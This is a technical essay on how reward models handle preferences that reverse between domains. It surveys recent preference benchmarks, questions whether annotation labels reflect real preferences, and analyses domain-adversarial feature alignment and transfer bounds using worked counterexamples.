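Several newer datasets hold the responses fixed, as the definition requires. Pitis and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo generate over 20,000 examples in which changing the context reverses the preference between two responses to the same prompt. Without the context, the preferred response is entirely ambiguous. They found that existing models use added context but often fail to give it full weight. They also trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on these examples, and it outperformed GPT-4 and the much larger Llama 3 70B at judging responses in context.

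*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) holds even the user's stated tastes fixed and varies only the situation. In one example, a user who drinks only single-origin coffee poured by hand asks what to order at a market stall. The assistant should recommend the pour-over if the user's wristband has enough credit for it, and the house coffee if the credit covers only the self-serve urn. The benchmark contains 1,227 such pairs of situations, and both situations in a pair share the same request and the same four replies. Two annotators who checked a sample of 200 pairs agreed 99.25% of the time on whether the user's preference should guide the answer. A language model wrote the situations and the researchers filtered them for clarity, so real cases will often be less clear-cut.

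The best of the eight models Lu and colleagues tested, Claude Opus 5, chose a suitable reply in both situations 66.4% of the time. When the models had to write their own answers, none got both right in more than 18.3% of pairs, mostly because they followed the stored preference in both situations. When the researchers removed the description of the situation and had five of the models choose again, the difference between how often the models used the preference when they should and when they shouldn't fell from over 50 points to about zero. This drop was inevitable because the two inputs had become identical, but a reward model without a domain cue is in the same position.

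A user may enjoy jokes and emojis in everyday chat but wouldn't want them in a letter asking a court clerk for more time. In *BenchPreS*, Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) gave ten models user preferences, such as a liking for jokes, and asked them to write formal messages. GPT-5.2 applied 41% of the preferences it should have left out, and Gemini 3 Pro applied 86%. The researchers excluded cases where the right answer might vary between cultures.

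Those two benchmarks test assistants, whereas *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tested 24 reward models. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four responses in different styles and, for each response, a prompt that makes it the best of the four. In a task about armed robbery, for instance, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation suitable for teenagers at a community safety workshop. The best model picked the right response out of four 49.27% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When comparing two responses, the highest accuracy was 69.97%.

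RMGAP contains no reversals in the strict sense, because the prompt changes along with the preferred response. But it shows that reward models often miss a difference in what people want even when the prompt spells it out. They are unlikely to do better when the only evidence is a domain cue, such as phrasing typical of a support chat. RMGAP's text is all synthetic and in English, and the paper notes that it leaves out cultural context and users' backgrounds.

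Zhang and colleagues showed the same prompts and replies, professionally translated, to 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each prompt, people chose between four replies, including a balanced one and two from opposite ends of a scale of values, such as secular and traditional. In all five countries, many people preferred the reply at each end, so a person's country is a poor guide to which reply they want. A reward model that treated each country as one domain with uniform preferences would serve large minorities badly, even if it predicted every majority's choice correctly.

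Community Alignment, which they collected afterwards, has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in those countries. For 2,582 of the prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of responses. If enough people from each of two groups judged them, researchers can look for reversals directly by comparing the groups' choices. Movva and colleagues found that the effects of some traits, such as recommending traditional, cautious choices, vary significantly with the annotator's country. But their regressions pool many prompts, so they don't identify the particular comparisons on which preferences reverse.

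### Whether the labels are preferences at all

All of this assumes that a label records something a person wants. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that it often doesn't. They draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion on, or made up an opinion on the spot from whatever the wording brought to mind.

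The evidence comes from annotators who rated the same or very similar material more than once on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 20% of these pairs of ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful prompts are, 36% did. One PRISM annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms annotator rated the harm of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100, and a reworded version at 0.

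These inconsistencies are partly systematic. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average, and removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Two domains could therefore appear to disagree about harm just because one had more inconsistent annotators. Repeating questions won't reveal every problem. If one annotator takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, both may answer consistently, even though clearer instructions might remove their disagreement.

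Other evidence suggests that many disagreements have good reasons. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people judged the same pair of responses. Annotators disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the pairs in one dataset and 24% in the other. The researchers read samples of these pairs and linked over 75% of the disagreements to causes such as an ambiguous prompt or the length and complexity of the responses. Length played a part in about 40%, while factual errors and other defects played a part in 14% and 24%. But the researchers inferred these reasons from the text and did not ask the annotators again later, so a whim about length would have looked the same as a firm preference.

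The objection is only partial. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and that comparing two concrete responses can be easier than answering an abstract survey question. Most of their measurements are scores for single items, which may shift even when a person's ranking of two responses stays the same. Even in PluriHarms, 71% of the ratings of equivalent prompts were within 15 points of each other. Still, their argument means that a reversal needs stronger evidence. The two groups should still disagree when annotators judge the same comparison again with different wording and the responses in a different order. Both groups should also understand the question in the same way.

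### Politeness, refusals and formatting

Translating a prompt can reverse which reply people prefer. *We Politely Insist* (2025) covers taarof, a Persian system of courtesy in which a person offered something should first decline. In one scenario, a colleague in Iran offers to share their lunch and a language model replies that it would love to try some. The reply is polite by general standards but breaks the custom because it accepts at once. If the prompt didn't mention Iran, Americans would probably prefer this reply to one that declines at first, while Iranians who read a Persian translation would probably prefer the one that declines. If so, a reward model would need to use the language to predict which reply people prefer, whereas the reward model in Wu and Choudhury's translation test could safely ignore it.

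In the actual scenario, the prompt mentions Iran, so any annotator who knows the custom should choose the reply that declines, wherever they live. The difference between the countries is then a difference in knowledge of the custom. Whether a case counts as a reversal therefore depends on how much context the prompt contains.

Preferences about refusals can also differ between domains. Suppose a user asks for a description of a poisoning from the victim's point of view. One reply is a vivid scene, and the other declines and explains how to get emergency help. People using a fiction-writing tool will want the scene, but in an app for patients the second reply is safer. The preference reverses even though the text is identical. If the user adds that the scene is for chapter three of a novel, the two groups may well agree. A reward model given neither the domain cue nor that extra sentence has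 to score the replies the same way for novelists and patients.

Length and formatting are harder to judge, because favoring them can be a bias in one domain and a real preference in another. On Chat Arena, headings, lists and bold text raise a response's win rate by 19 points with length held constant. Voters may be rewarding answers that look thorough, which would be a reason to remove the effect. But some people have good reasons to like lists. One Community Alignment annotator planning a bike tour explained that "the list format helps me better read and understand the route planned". In the same dataset, writing in paragraphs instead of lists lowers a response's win rate by 48 points on average, yet Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. Headings and bold text would be useless in a voice assistant, which reads its answers aloud.

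The fixed-comparison test can establish that voice users and Arena voters choose differently, but it can't show which choices reflect a bias. To determine that, researchers need to know why people chose as they did, or whether they were better off with the response they chose. Movva and colleagues' study can't reveal whether domains differ in the length they prefer, because its regressions hold length constant. A developer who read only those results could miss that support customers want shorter answers.

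### Which differences to honour

Even when a difference in preference is real and stable, a developer may be right not to reproduce it in a reward model. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Chat Arena's votes and tested it on the safety questions in RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models. It chose the right response 8.9% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. Because the votes often favoured toxic content, they then reversed the labels on the 1,000 comparisons where voters' dislike of refusals was most relevant. This raised accuracy on the safety questions to 46.2% without reducing performance on the rest of the benchmark.

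Few people would object to that, but other cases are less obvious. A company that serves Iranian users has good reason to follow taarof. It has less reason to give each user only the political opinions they already like, even if users would consistently prefer that. Movva and colleagues suggest that developers look at which preferences vary between people and personalise only those with little potential for harm. For example, they estimated each annotator's taste for paragraphs or lists from up to 16 conversations and kept everything else the same for everyone. This slightly improved predictions of the annotator's other choices.

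Developers can make such decisions only if they know what the differences are. Domain-invariant training doesn't reveal them, because the critic uses no preference labels. It also doesn't filter out bad preferences in the source. If a company trained a reward model on Chat Arena's votes and aligned its features with those of a homework tutor for children, the voters' preference for unsafe answers could carry over into how the model scores the tutor's answers.

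## How aligning features removes a difference in preferences

Feature alignment can leave a reward model unable to represent a difference in preferences, even when the original text contained everything needed to predict what each group wants. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows how this happens with an example on a number line.

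### A perfect rule that alignment destroys

In the example, every input x is a single number and every label is 0 or 1. Source inputs lie evenly between −1 and 0, and target inputs lie evenly between 1 and 2. The labels are:

source: 1 if x > −1/2, otherwise 0

target: 1 if x < 3/2, otherwise 0

Answering 1 whenever x is between −1/2 and 3/2, and 0 otherwise, is correct for every input in both domains. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1, so no critic can distinguish them. But above 1/2 the source label is now 1 and the target label is 0, and below 1/2 the labels are reversed. Any answer a rule gives at a point is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other. This makes the rule's joint error (its source error rate plus its target error rate) exactly 1, so a rule that makes no mistakes on the source gets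 every target input wrong.

With such a rule, the source error and the distance between the domains are both zero, so training appears to have succeeded. But the joint error of the best available rule has risen from 0 to 1, and nobody can measure this error without target labels.

The same numbers can describe preferences. Suppose two replies to a question differ only in formality, and x records how much more informal the first reply is than the second. For forum comparisons, x runs from −1 (the first reply is much more formal) to 0 (it is much more informal). For support comparisons, x runs from 1 to 2 in the same way. A label of 1 means that people prefer the first reply, so forum voters choose the more informal reply and customers choose the more formal one. Before alignment, x gives both the domain and the difference in informality, which is enough to get every comparison right. Alignment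 removes the domain and keeps the difference in informality. A reward model trained on the forum votes then scores the more informal reply higher in both domains, so it gets every support comparison wrong.

### The least possible error

The same reasoning gives a formula for any pair of domains. Let z be the aligned features of a comparison, covering both responses, and suppose z has the same distribution in the source and the target. Let η_S(z) be the probability that people in the source prefer the first response when the features are z, and η_T(z) be the same probability for the target.

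If the reward model picks the first response, it is wrong with probability 1 − η_S(z) in the source and 1 − η_T(z) in the target, which adds up to 2 − η_S(z) − η_T(z). If it picks the second, the total is η_S(z) + η_T(z). The best it can do is choose the smaller total at every z. Each z is equally common in both domains, so the least joint error is

average over z of min(η_S(z) + η_T(z), 2 − η_S(z) − η_T(z))

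If everyone within a domain agrees, each probability is 0 or 1. The minimum is then 0 where the two domains agree and 1 where they disagree, so the least joint error equals the reversal share.

When opinions within a domain are mixed, even a model that knows the domain makes some mistakes. If 82% of forum voters and 18% of customers prefer the router joke, a model that knows the domain is wrong 18% of the time in each, for a joint error of 0.36. Without the domain, the joint error is 1. More generally, suppose the share preferring the first response is 1/2 + a in one domain and 1/2 − b in the other, with a and b positive. The joint error is 1 − a − b with the domain cue and 1 − |a − b| without it, so removing the cue costs

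2 × min(a, b)

For the joke, the loss from removing the cue is 2 × 0.32 = 0.64. It would be only 0.10 if 45% of customers preferred the joke, and it is zero where the two majorities agree.

If people in both domains follow the Bradley-Terry formula, a single score can reach this minimum. This score is the sum of the two groups' scores, since the first response has the higher sum exactly when η_S + η_T is greater than 1. A developer would need labels from both domains to learn it.

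DIAL aligns the features of single responses, which is a weaker condition than aligning whole comparisons. Two domains might contain the same mix of formal and informal replies but pair them differently, and then the formula wouldn't hold exactly. But if two replies on the forum have the same features as two replies in the support chat, the reward model must rank both pairs the same way.

Suppose practical detail decides 70% of comparisons, and all forum voters and customers want more of it. Informality decides the other 30%, and all forum voters like it while all customers dislike it.

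| Reward model | Accuracy on the forum | Accuracy in the support chat |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the domain cue, trained on labels from both | 100% | 100% |
| Aligned, trained on forum labels only | 100% | 70% |
| Aligned, trained on support labels only | 70% | 100% |
| Aligned, trained on equal numbers of labels from both | 85% | 85% |

In the last row, the conflicting labels cancel out, so the model gives formal and informal replies equal scores and chooses between them at random. With aligned features, the two accuracies add up to at most 170%.

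The problem for customers may also be worse than an accuracy of 70% suggests, because an assistant trained on the scores can make every answer more informal, including answers to questions where practical detail would have decided the comparison.

Alignment could also help customers by accident. Informal replies are probably more common on the forum than in the support chat, so informality reveals the domain, and the critic pushes the language model to remove it from its features. If it did, the reward model would guess on those comparisons and reach 85% in the support chat instead of 70%. But the forum labels push the language model to keep informality, because it predicts votes. The outcome depends on how heavily training weights the distance between domains.

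### Matching the wrong responses

Making two distributions equal doesn't determine which source text should have the same features as which target text. *Risk Bounds for Unsupervised Cross-Domain Mapping with IPMs* (2018) calls this "the alignment problem" and notes that it doesn't depend on the size of the training set, so more unlabelled support chats would not solve it.

The number-line example has a second perfect alignment. It adds 1 to every source input, as before, but replaces every target input x with 2 − x. The target inputs again lie evenly between 0 and 1, but in reverse order. A label of 1 now means "above 1/2" in both domains, so one rule labels every input correctly. For replies, this means that informal forum answers share their features with formal support answers, and the feature represents something like "suits the people here".

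So alignment doesn't have to destroy a difference in preferences. But both maps give the same distributions and the same source error, so the training data gives no basis for choosing the helpful one. If customers had liked informality, the reversed map would have got every support comparison wrong.

*Domain Transfer Becomes Identifiable via a Single Alignment* (Shrestha, Timilsina and colleagues, 2026) studies the same ambiguity in methods that translate examples from one domain into another. If the source data follow a bell curve with mean μ, replacing every x with 2μ − x leaves the distribution unchanged. A translation method could make this replacement first and still match the target distribution perfectly. In tests on images, methods that matched only the distributions turned a handwritten 7 into a different digit.

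They prove that a single correctly matched pair of examples can rule out all the wrong maps if each part of the input affects a sufficiently distinctive set of outputs. For example, the swap moves every point except μ, so a randomly drawn pair will almost certainly rule it out.

A matched pair would not help with the router joke, though. It would show that a joke on the forum corresponds to a joke in the support chat, and no shared rule can satisfy both groups under that match. A developer needs a labeled preference comparison from the target domain to choose between the two maps on the number line. One is enough if everyone in that domain agrees.

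Language models tend to represent similar meanings in similar ways before alignment starts, so small updates will probably match jokes with other jokes more readily than with lists of settings. This helps when preferences agree across domains, as in the translation tests, but not when they reverse. Alignment could also still match different meanings, as Wu and Choudhury recognise with their hypothetical case of fruits matched to vegetables.

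### Losing information that preferences depend on

Alignment can even make groups who want the same things appear to have opposite preferences. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath, 2019) gives an example with points in a square that also applies to comparisons between replies. Suppose everyone prefers the more detailed of two replies. The more detailed reply is always the more formal one on the forum and the more informal one in the support chat. Differences in detail have the same distribution in both domains, as do differences in informality.

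A model restricted to one feature can therefore align the domains perfectly by keeping either detail or informality. Both choices also fit the forum labels perfectly, because the more formal reply there is always the more detailed one, so the training loss is zero either way. In the support chat, a model that kept detail gets every comparison right, while a model that kept informality gets every comparison wrong.

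The problem arises because the map from text to features is not invertible, so the original input cannot be recovered from its features. A map that hides the domain can't be invertible across both domains. On the number line, for example, an aligned value of 0.25 could have come from −0.75 in the source or 1.25 in the target. When several inputs share the same features, the preference at those features is an average over the inputs, weighted by how common each input is in the domain.

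In the earlier case, everyone likes jokes only in reply to light-hearted questions, which make up 80% of forum questions but 20% of support questions. If the joke wins 60% of comparisons on light-hearted questions and 40% on serious ones, a model that uses the question's seriousness will be wrong 40% of the time in each domain. But seriousness reveals the domain, so the critic pushes the language model to discard it. Without it, the joke appears to win 56% of the time on the forum and 44% in the support chat. A model trained on the forum votes will then always pick the joke, and will be wrong 44% of the time on the forum and 56% in the support chat.

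Johansson and colleagues derive a bound on the target error that includes this effect:

target error ≤ weighted source error + M × support gap + information loss

The weighted source error weights each source example by how much more common its features are in the target than in the source, except in regions where the source has too few examples for this to be reliable. The support gap measures how much of the target lies in these regions, and M is the largest possible loss on one example. The information loss is the model's error on target texts minus the error it would have if their labels followed the source's preferences for texts with the same features.

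In the joke example, alignment has made the features equally common in both domains, so the weighted source error equals the source error of 0.44 and the support gap is zero. The information loss is 0.56 − 0.44 = 0.12. The three terms add up to the target error of 0.56. A developer can estimate the first two terms from source labels and unlabelled target texts, but needs target labels to estimate the third. Without them, the developer would expect an error of 0.44 when the actual error is 0.56.

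The information loss is zero if the map is invertible, or if whatever it discards matters equally in both domains. But an invertible map can't make the source cover more of the target than it already does, so bringing separate domains together requires discarding something. Johansson and colleagues suggest limiting this loss by training the features so that a network can reconstruct the original input from them.

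They also argue that transfer doesn't require equal distributions. If the forum has enough questions of every kind that customers ask, the support gap can be zero even though the proportions differ. A developer could then give more weight to forum comparisons about serious questions instead of aligning the features. But all of this assumes that people in both domains would label the same comparison the same way. If customers and forum voters prefer opposite replies to the same question, extra weight on the forum's serious questions won't help, and the bound no longer applies.

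### Would the reward model have known anyway?

The strongest objection to blaming alignment is that a developer without target labels couldn't have learned about the reversal anyway. In the example with 70% shared preferences, a model trained on forum votes with its domain cue intact will probably pick informal replies for customers too. It would then get 70% of their comparisons right, the same as the aligned model.

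Johansson and colleagues point out that if two rules fit the source labels and the unlabelled target texts equally well but disagree about the target, no method can identify the right one from the data without further assumptions. Ordinary training might not even preserve the cue. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2025) prove in *Domain Feature Collapse* that, under idealised conditions, a classifier trained on one domain discards all information that only identifies the domain, because that information doesn't help predict the labels.

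The objection is right about the moment of transfer. The least joint error is the error of the best rule that could be fit with labels from both domains, and a model trained only on forum votes was unlikely to find that rule with or without alignment. Alignment does most of its added harm through what it prevents later.

Suppose the company then collects a few hundred comparisons from customers. If the features still contain the domain cue in a usable form, the company can refit only the reward head without changing the scores of forum replies. If the features are fully aligned and both domains share one reward head, every change that suits customers makes the model worse for forum voters.

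A separate reward head for the support chat would solve this if the features still record informality, but they may not record other things that customers care about. For example, customers may want replies to mention their warranty, while forum voters don't care. Training on the forum labels wouldn't teach the language model to keep this information, and training against the critic would push the model to discard it, since warranties come up mainly in support chats. The company would then have to retrain the features, which usually takes far more data than fitting a small reward head.

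Image classification offers some evidence that alignment makes poor use of a few target labels. Saito, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Semi-supervised Domain Adaptation via Minimax Entropy*, gave classifiers one or three labelled target images per class. Methods that aligned the features often did no better than training on all the labelled images, and sometimes did worse. The labels meant the same thing in both domains, so a reversal did not cause these failures. Saito and colleagues think that alignment can produce ambiguous target features near the boundaries between classes.

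Alignment also stops a detector that reads the aligned features from warning a company when its reward model receives texts unlike those it was trained on. Alignment removes the information the critic could use to distinguish support chats from forum posts, so the detector can't distinguish them either. Yang and colleagues measured a similar loss in image classifiers. One detector for a classifier of colon tissue had a false-positive rate of 61.2% when the unfamiliar images came from other domains, such as handwritten digits and chest X-rays. Adding a filter that used features from a separate pretrained model cut this to 0.7%. The classifier had lost its domain information through training on a single domain, not through adversarial alignment, but the same remedy should work for reward models. The company can avoid this harm fairly easily by keeping a copy of the original language model for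 its detector.

A wrong match can be worse than no adaptation. On the number line, a model that learned "answer 1 if x is above −1/2" from the source would answer 1 for every target input and be right half the time, but after the first alignment it is wrong every time. In the example with 70% shared preferences, a bad match could pair detailed forum replies with vague support replies. The model would then get the comparisons about detail wrong, and its accuracy in the support chat would be at most 30%.

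When both domains have labels, missing information can't explain the error. A company might combine forum votes with customer comparisons and still align the features, hoping to make the reward model more robust. The labels already show that the two groups have opposite preferences, and a model with the domain cue could learn both. Alignment directly causes the error by removing that cue.

Training can remove a cue from the features without losing the difference in preferences if another part of the model has information about whose preferences to predict. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) give the example that people want different degrees of conciseness in summaries and creative writing. In an experiment with HH-RLHF, they used separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, some of them synthetic. In the original data, the two objectives go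 with different types of prompt. They trained an adversary to reduce the information about prompt type in the features, but gave each objective its own reward head.

The models were then tested on prompts of the type normally paired with the other objective. Separate heads with the adversary were more accurate than separate heads alone, which were more accurate than a single head that received the objective as an extra input. But when the training data contained no such mismatched pairs, all three models scored just below 55% on them. The separate heads preserved the difference between the objectives, but the models still needed labels showing how each objective applied to both types of prompt.

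### When alignment is only partial

The exact results above assume that alignment removes the domain cue completely, which it rarely does. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained text classifiers against an adversary that tried to predict demographic facts about the author. By the end of training, the adversary did no better than chance, but a new classifier trained on the final features predicted those facts substantially better. The features may therefore still contain a domain cue even when the critic can't separate the domains during training.

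Newer methods have the same weakness. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) could partly recover attributes such as gender after applying existing methods meant to remove them, including methods that fine-tune the language model. Their own method erases more, but they find a trade-off between erasing an attribute and performing well on the main task. The trade-off is milder for more capable language models, whose features better separate the attribute from the information needed for the task.

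Johansson and colleagues found that aligned features can also retain most of what the target task needs. They aligned two sets of digit images, then kept the features fixed and refitted the final layer on target labels. The refitted model was almost as accurate as one trained on target labels from the start, so the features still distinguished the digits. But each digit had the same label in both domains, so the experiment doesn't show that the features would have preserved a difference in preferences.

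How much a partial cue helps can be worked out for comparisons where preferences reverse and everyone within each domain agrees. Let A be the accuracy of the best possible classifier at telling the domains apart from the features of these comparisons, with equal numbers from each domain. The least joint error on them is

2 × (1 − A)

This is 1 when the classifier can only guess, 0.5 when it is right 75% of the time, and 0 when it is always right. In the example where 30% of comparisons reverse, the least joint error over all comparisons is 0.15 with a 75% accurate classifier, compared with 0.30 under perfect alignment. An ordinary reward head may have a higher error than 0.15, because a weighted sum may be unable to use a cue that only a more flexible classifier can find.

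## What the transfer bounds guarantee and what they assume

Without labels from the target domain, a developer can't measure how often a reward model misranks responses there, but a mathematical bound can put an upper limit on that error rate. In *A theory of learning from different domains*, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010) proved the bound that much of the work on domain-invariant features relies on. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on existing users' email that has to work for a new user. They expect the existing users' email to help "under the assumption that users generally agree on what is spam".

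### Source error, divergence and joint error

The bound applies to a fixed set of rules, such as every ranking that a reward head could produce from given features. For any rule h in the set,

target error of h ≤ source error of h + ½d + λ*

The source error is the share of source comparisons that h gets wrong.

The divergence, d, measures how much the two domains differ in ways that could affect these rules. For any two rules in the set, the gap is the difference between how often they disagree in one domain and how often they disagree in the other. If they disagree on 10% of forum comparisons and 40% of support comparisons, the gap is 0.30. The largest gap for any two rules is ½d. Estimating d requires no preference labels, only a classifier that distinguishes source inputs from target inputs. If the best classifier of a suitable kind is right 75% of the time, ½d is 0.50, and if it does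 no better than chance, d is zero.

The last term, λ*, is the least joint error of any single rule in the set. (It is unrelated to λ, the weight in DIAL's training loss.)

To prove the bound, let h* be the rule with the least joint error. On the target, h is wrong only where h* is wrong or where h and h* disagree. By the definition of d, they disagree on the target at most ½d more often than on the source. On the source, they disagree only where one of them is wrong. The target error of h is therefore at most its source error plus ½d plus λ*, where λ* is the sum of h*'s errors on the source and the target.

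Estimating d from a finite sample adds a fourth term, which grows with the complexity of the rules and shrinks with the amount of data. For a weighted sum of 2,048 features (the size of DIAL's reward head) and 20,000 unlabelled comparisons from each domain, this term is about 5.9. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the bound puts no useful limit on the error of a reward model this size. It is still useful for showing which quantities decide whether transfer works.

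### The term that training cannot measure

Adversarial alignment targets the first two terms, but λ* depends on what people in the target prefer, and the training data contains no record of that. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues acknowledge that a large λ* rules out learning a good target rule from source labels alone. They treat a small λ* as the most relevant case, which is reasonable for tasks like tagging parts of speech, where the right answer depends on general properties of language. For preferences, however, a developer needs to find out whether λ* is small.

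No rule's joint error can be below λ*, so its target error is at least λ* minus its source error. If alignment reduces the divergence to zero and the source error is also zero, the upper and lower limits meet and the target error is exactly λ*. This happens in the earlier example with 70% shared preferences, where λ* is 0.30.

Training can also change λ*. Johansson and colleagues point out that the standard bounds hold for a fixed representation and ignore information that the features lose. A developer who retrains the features therefore has to use the new λ*, which may be larger. In the counterexample with joint error 1, rules that split the number line at a single point have a λ* of 0.5 on the original inputs. Shifting both domains onto the same interval raises λ* to 1, while the mirrored alignment lowers it to 0.

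Target labels reduce the dependence on λ*. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues also analyse training that gives weight α to errors on labelled target examples and 1 − α to errors on source examples. This weighted error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½d + λ*), so with α = 0.8, a λ* of 0.30 adds only 0.06 to the bound. But a high α makes the model depend heavily on the target sample, which may be small, so the best α depends on how many labels each domain has and how far apart the domains are.

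### Measuring the disagreement directly

Zhao and colleagues replace λ* with the distance between the two domains' labelling rules. Write f_S for the probability that people in the source prefer the first response, given the input, and f_T for the same probability in the target. Their bound is

target error ≤ source error + divergence + average of |f_S − f_T|

They use the smaller of two averages, one over source inputs and one over target inputs. They also define the divergence slightly differently, but it is still zero when the domains are perfectly aligned.

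The new term is easier to interpret. If 82% of forum voters and 18% of customers prefer the router joke, the term equals 0.82 − 0.18 = 0.64. A model that picks the joke is wrong 18% of the time on the forum, and with aligned features the bound on its target error is 0.18 + 0 + 0.64 = 0.82, which is exactly its error on customers. The earlier bound is much looser here, at 1.18, because any choice between the two replies has a joint error of 1, so λ* is 1.

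When everyone within each domain agrees and the features are aligned, the new term equals the reversal share. Otherwise it also counts differences that don't reverse the majority. If 82% of voters and 60% of customers prefer the joke, the term is 0.22, even though most people in both groups prefer the joke. It makes sense for a bound on error to count this difference, because a model that picks the joke is wrong for 18% of voters and 40% of customers.

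However, the theorem as stated is missing an assumption. Its proof assumes that f_S and f_T belong to the set of rules that defines the divergence, but the theorem is stated for any set. Suppose the set contains only "always pick the first response" and "always pick the second". These rules disagree on every comparison in any domain, so the divergence is zero. Now suppose people prefer the first response in every source comparison and the second in every target comparison, and no comparison appears in both domains. One labelling rule can fit both domains, so the last term is also zero. "Always pick the first" then has a source error of 0 and a target error of 1, which violates the bound. Adding f_S and f_T to the set fixes the proof. In practice, a low measured divergence means little unless the critic is flexible enough to detect differences in whatever people's preferences depend on.

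### Assumptions that no method can avoid

A cleverer algorithm might seem able to manage without these conditions. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that none can if it has only source labels and unlabelled target data. They consider three assumptions:

- The two domains have similar inputs, so the divergence is small.
- One rule does well in both domains, so λ* is small.
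- People would label the same input the same way in both domains, which is covariate shift.

The first two together are enough for successful transfer. Covariate shift can't replace either of them.

One of their examples, adapted here to preferences, shows why covariate shift is such a weak assumption. 100 forum comparisons and 100 support comparisons alternate along a line. Forum voters always prefer the second reply, and customers always prefer the first. Each available rule picks the first reply up to some point on the line and the second reply after it. Any stretch of the line contains almost the same share of each domain's comparisons, so ½d is only 0.01. Covariate shift holds because no comparison occurs in both domains. Yet λ* is 0.99, and a rule that fits all the forum votes gets at least 99% of the support comparisons wrong.

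The proof extends this to every algorithm, including DIAL, by comparing two versions of the problem that have the same training data and differ only in the hidden target preferences. In one version customers always prefer the first reply, and in the other they always prefer the second. The algorithm can't tell the versions apart because it receives the same data in both. Any model it produces has error rates in the two versions that add up to 1. In at least one version, the algorithm therefore has at least a 50% chance of producing a model that is wrong at least half the time.

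Two sets of conversations rarely contain an identical comparison, so almost any two datasets are consistent with the claim that people would label the same comparison the same way. The claim is useful only if we also assume that similar comparisons get similar labels.

A small λ* doesn't help much either if the domains are far apart. Suppose customers ask only about warranties, which make up 1% of forum comparisons, and none of the forum's warranty comparisons is identical to a customer's. A rule can get every warranty comparison on the forum wrong and still have only 1% error on the forum. So whichever replies customers prefer, some rule may do well in both domains, but knowing that λ* is small doesn't let us identify that rule.

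Ben-David, Luu and colleagues also examine reweighting, in which the developer gives more weight to source examples that resemble the target. In one example, a rule trained on the unweighted source data gets every target input wrong, and reweighting reduces the error to zero. A second example uses the same source data and unlabelled target data but flips the target labels, so the unweighted rule is right every time and reweighting raises the error to 100%. Both examples have the same divergence and a small λ*. Without target labels, a developer can't tell which case applies.

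Even under stronger assumptions, adaptation may require too many examples to be practical. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that even when the domains are closely related and a simple rule fits the target perfectly, the number of examples needed can grow without limit as the range of possible inputs grows. Most of these examples can be unlabelled target data, which is easy to collect, but the range of possible texts is enormous.

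### The theorem behind DIAL

The theorem that Wu and Choudhury offer in support of DIAL has only two terms on the right:

target error ≤ source error + 2 × K × L_σ × W(source, target)

K is the most the reward model's score can change when the input moves by a distance of 1. L_σ is the steepest slope of σ, which is 1/4, and W is the Wasserstein distance. The error is the average probability that the reward model gives the losing response, σ(r(x, losing) − r(x, winning)).

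DIAL's training method comes from *Wasserstein Distance Guided Representation Learning for Domain Adaptation* (2017), whose bound includes λ*. Wu and Choudhury drop λ* and instead assume that a single true reward function, f, determines which response wins in both domains.

Assuming that r changes gradually isn't enough to prove the bound. It ensures that σ(r(x,a) − r(x,b)), the function used in the proof, has similar values for similar inputs. But that function omits f, and the error also depends on which response wins. Since f can reverse the winner between two almost identical prompts, the error can differ sharply between them.

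A small example shows the problem. Give each prompt a position on a line and each response a quality q, and let the reward model's score be simply q, so that K = 1. Every prompt has one response with q = 0 and one with q = 4. The source prompt is at position 0, where people prefer the response with q = 4. The target prompt is at position 0.1, where people prefer the response with q = 0. A single true reward, f = q × (1 − 20 × position), produces both preferences. Then:

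- The source error is σ(0 − 4) = 0.018.
- The distance between the domains is 0.1, because each response only has to move from one prompt to the other.
- The theorem's limit on the target error is 0.018 + 2 × 1 × ¼ × 0.1 = 0.068.
- The actual target error is σ(4 − 0) = 0.982.

Assuming a single true reward f doesn't rule out a preference reversal between the two groups. Suppose nearly the same question about a router is posted on the forum and typed into the support chat. If the wording reveals where the question comes from, f can give the two groups opposite preferences.

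Restoring λ* makes the bound correct. A reward model with a slope of at most 1 can change each score by at most 0.1 between the two prompts, so it can't satisfy both groups, and its joint error is at least 0.95. With this term, the bound limits the target error to about 1.07, which is correct but too loose to be useful.

The two-term form can also be saved by assuming that preferences change gradually. Suppose the share of people who prefer response a to response b depends on the comparison in the same way in both domains, and changes by at most L_p when the comparison moves by a distance of 1. Then

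target error ≤ source error + (2 × K × L_σ + L_p) × W(source comparisons, target comparisons)

In the example, the share falls from 100% to 0% over a distance of 0.1, so L_p is at least 10 and the bound again exceeds 1. The bound is informative only if preferences change little over the distance between the domains. Requiring f to change gradually would not be enough, because the error depends on f only through which option wins. Multiplying f by 0.001 makes it change very gradually but leaves every winner the same.

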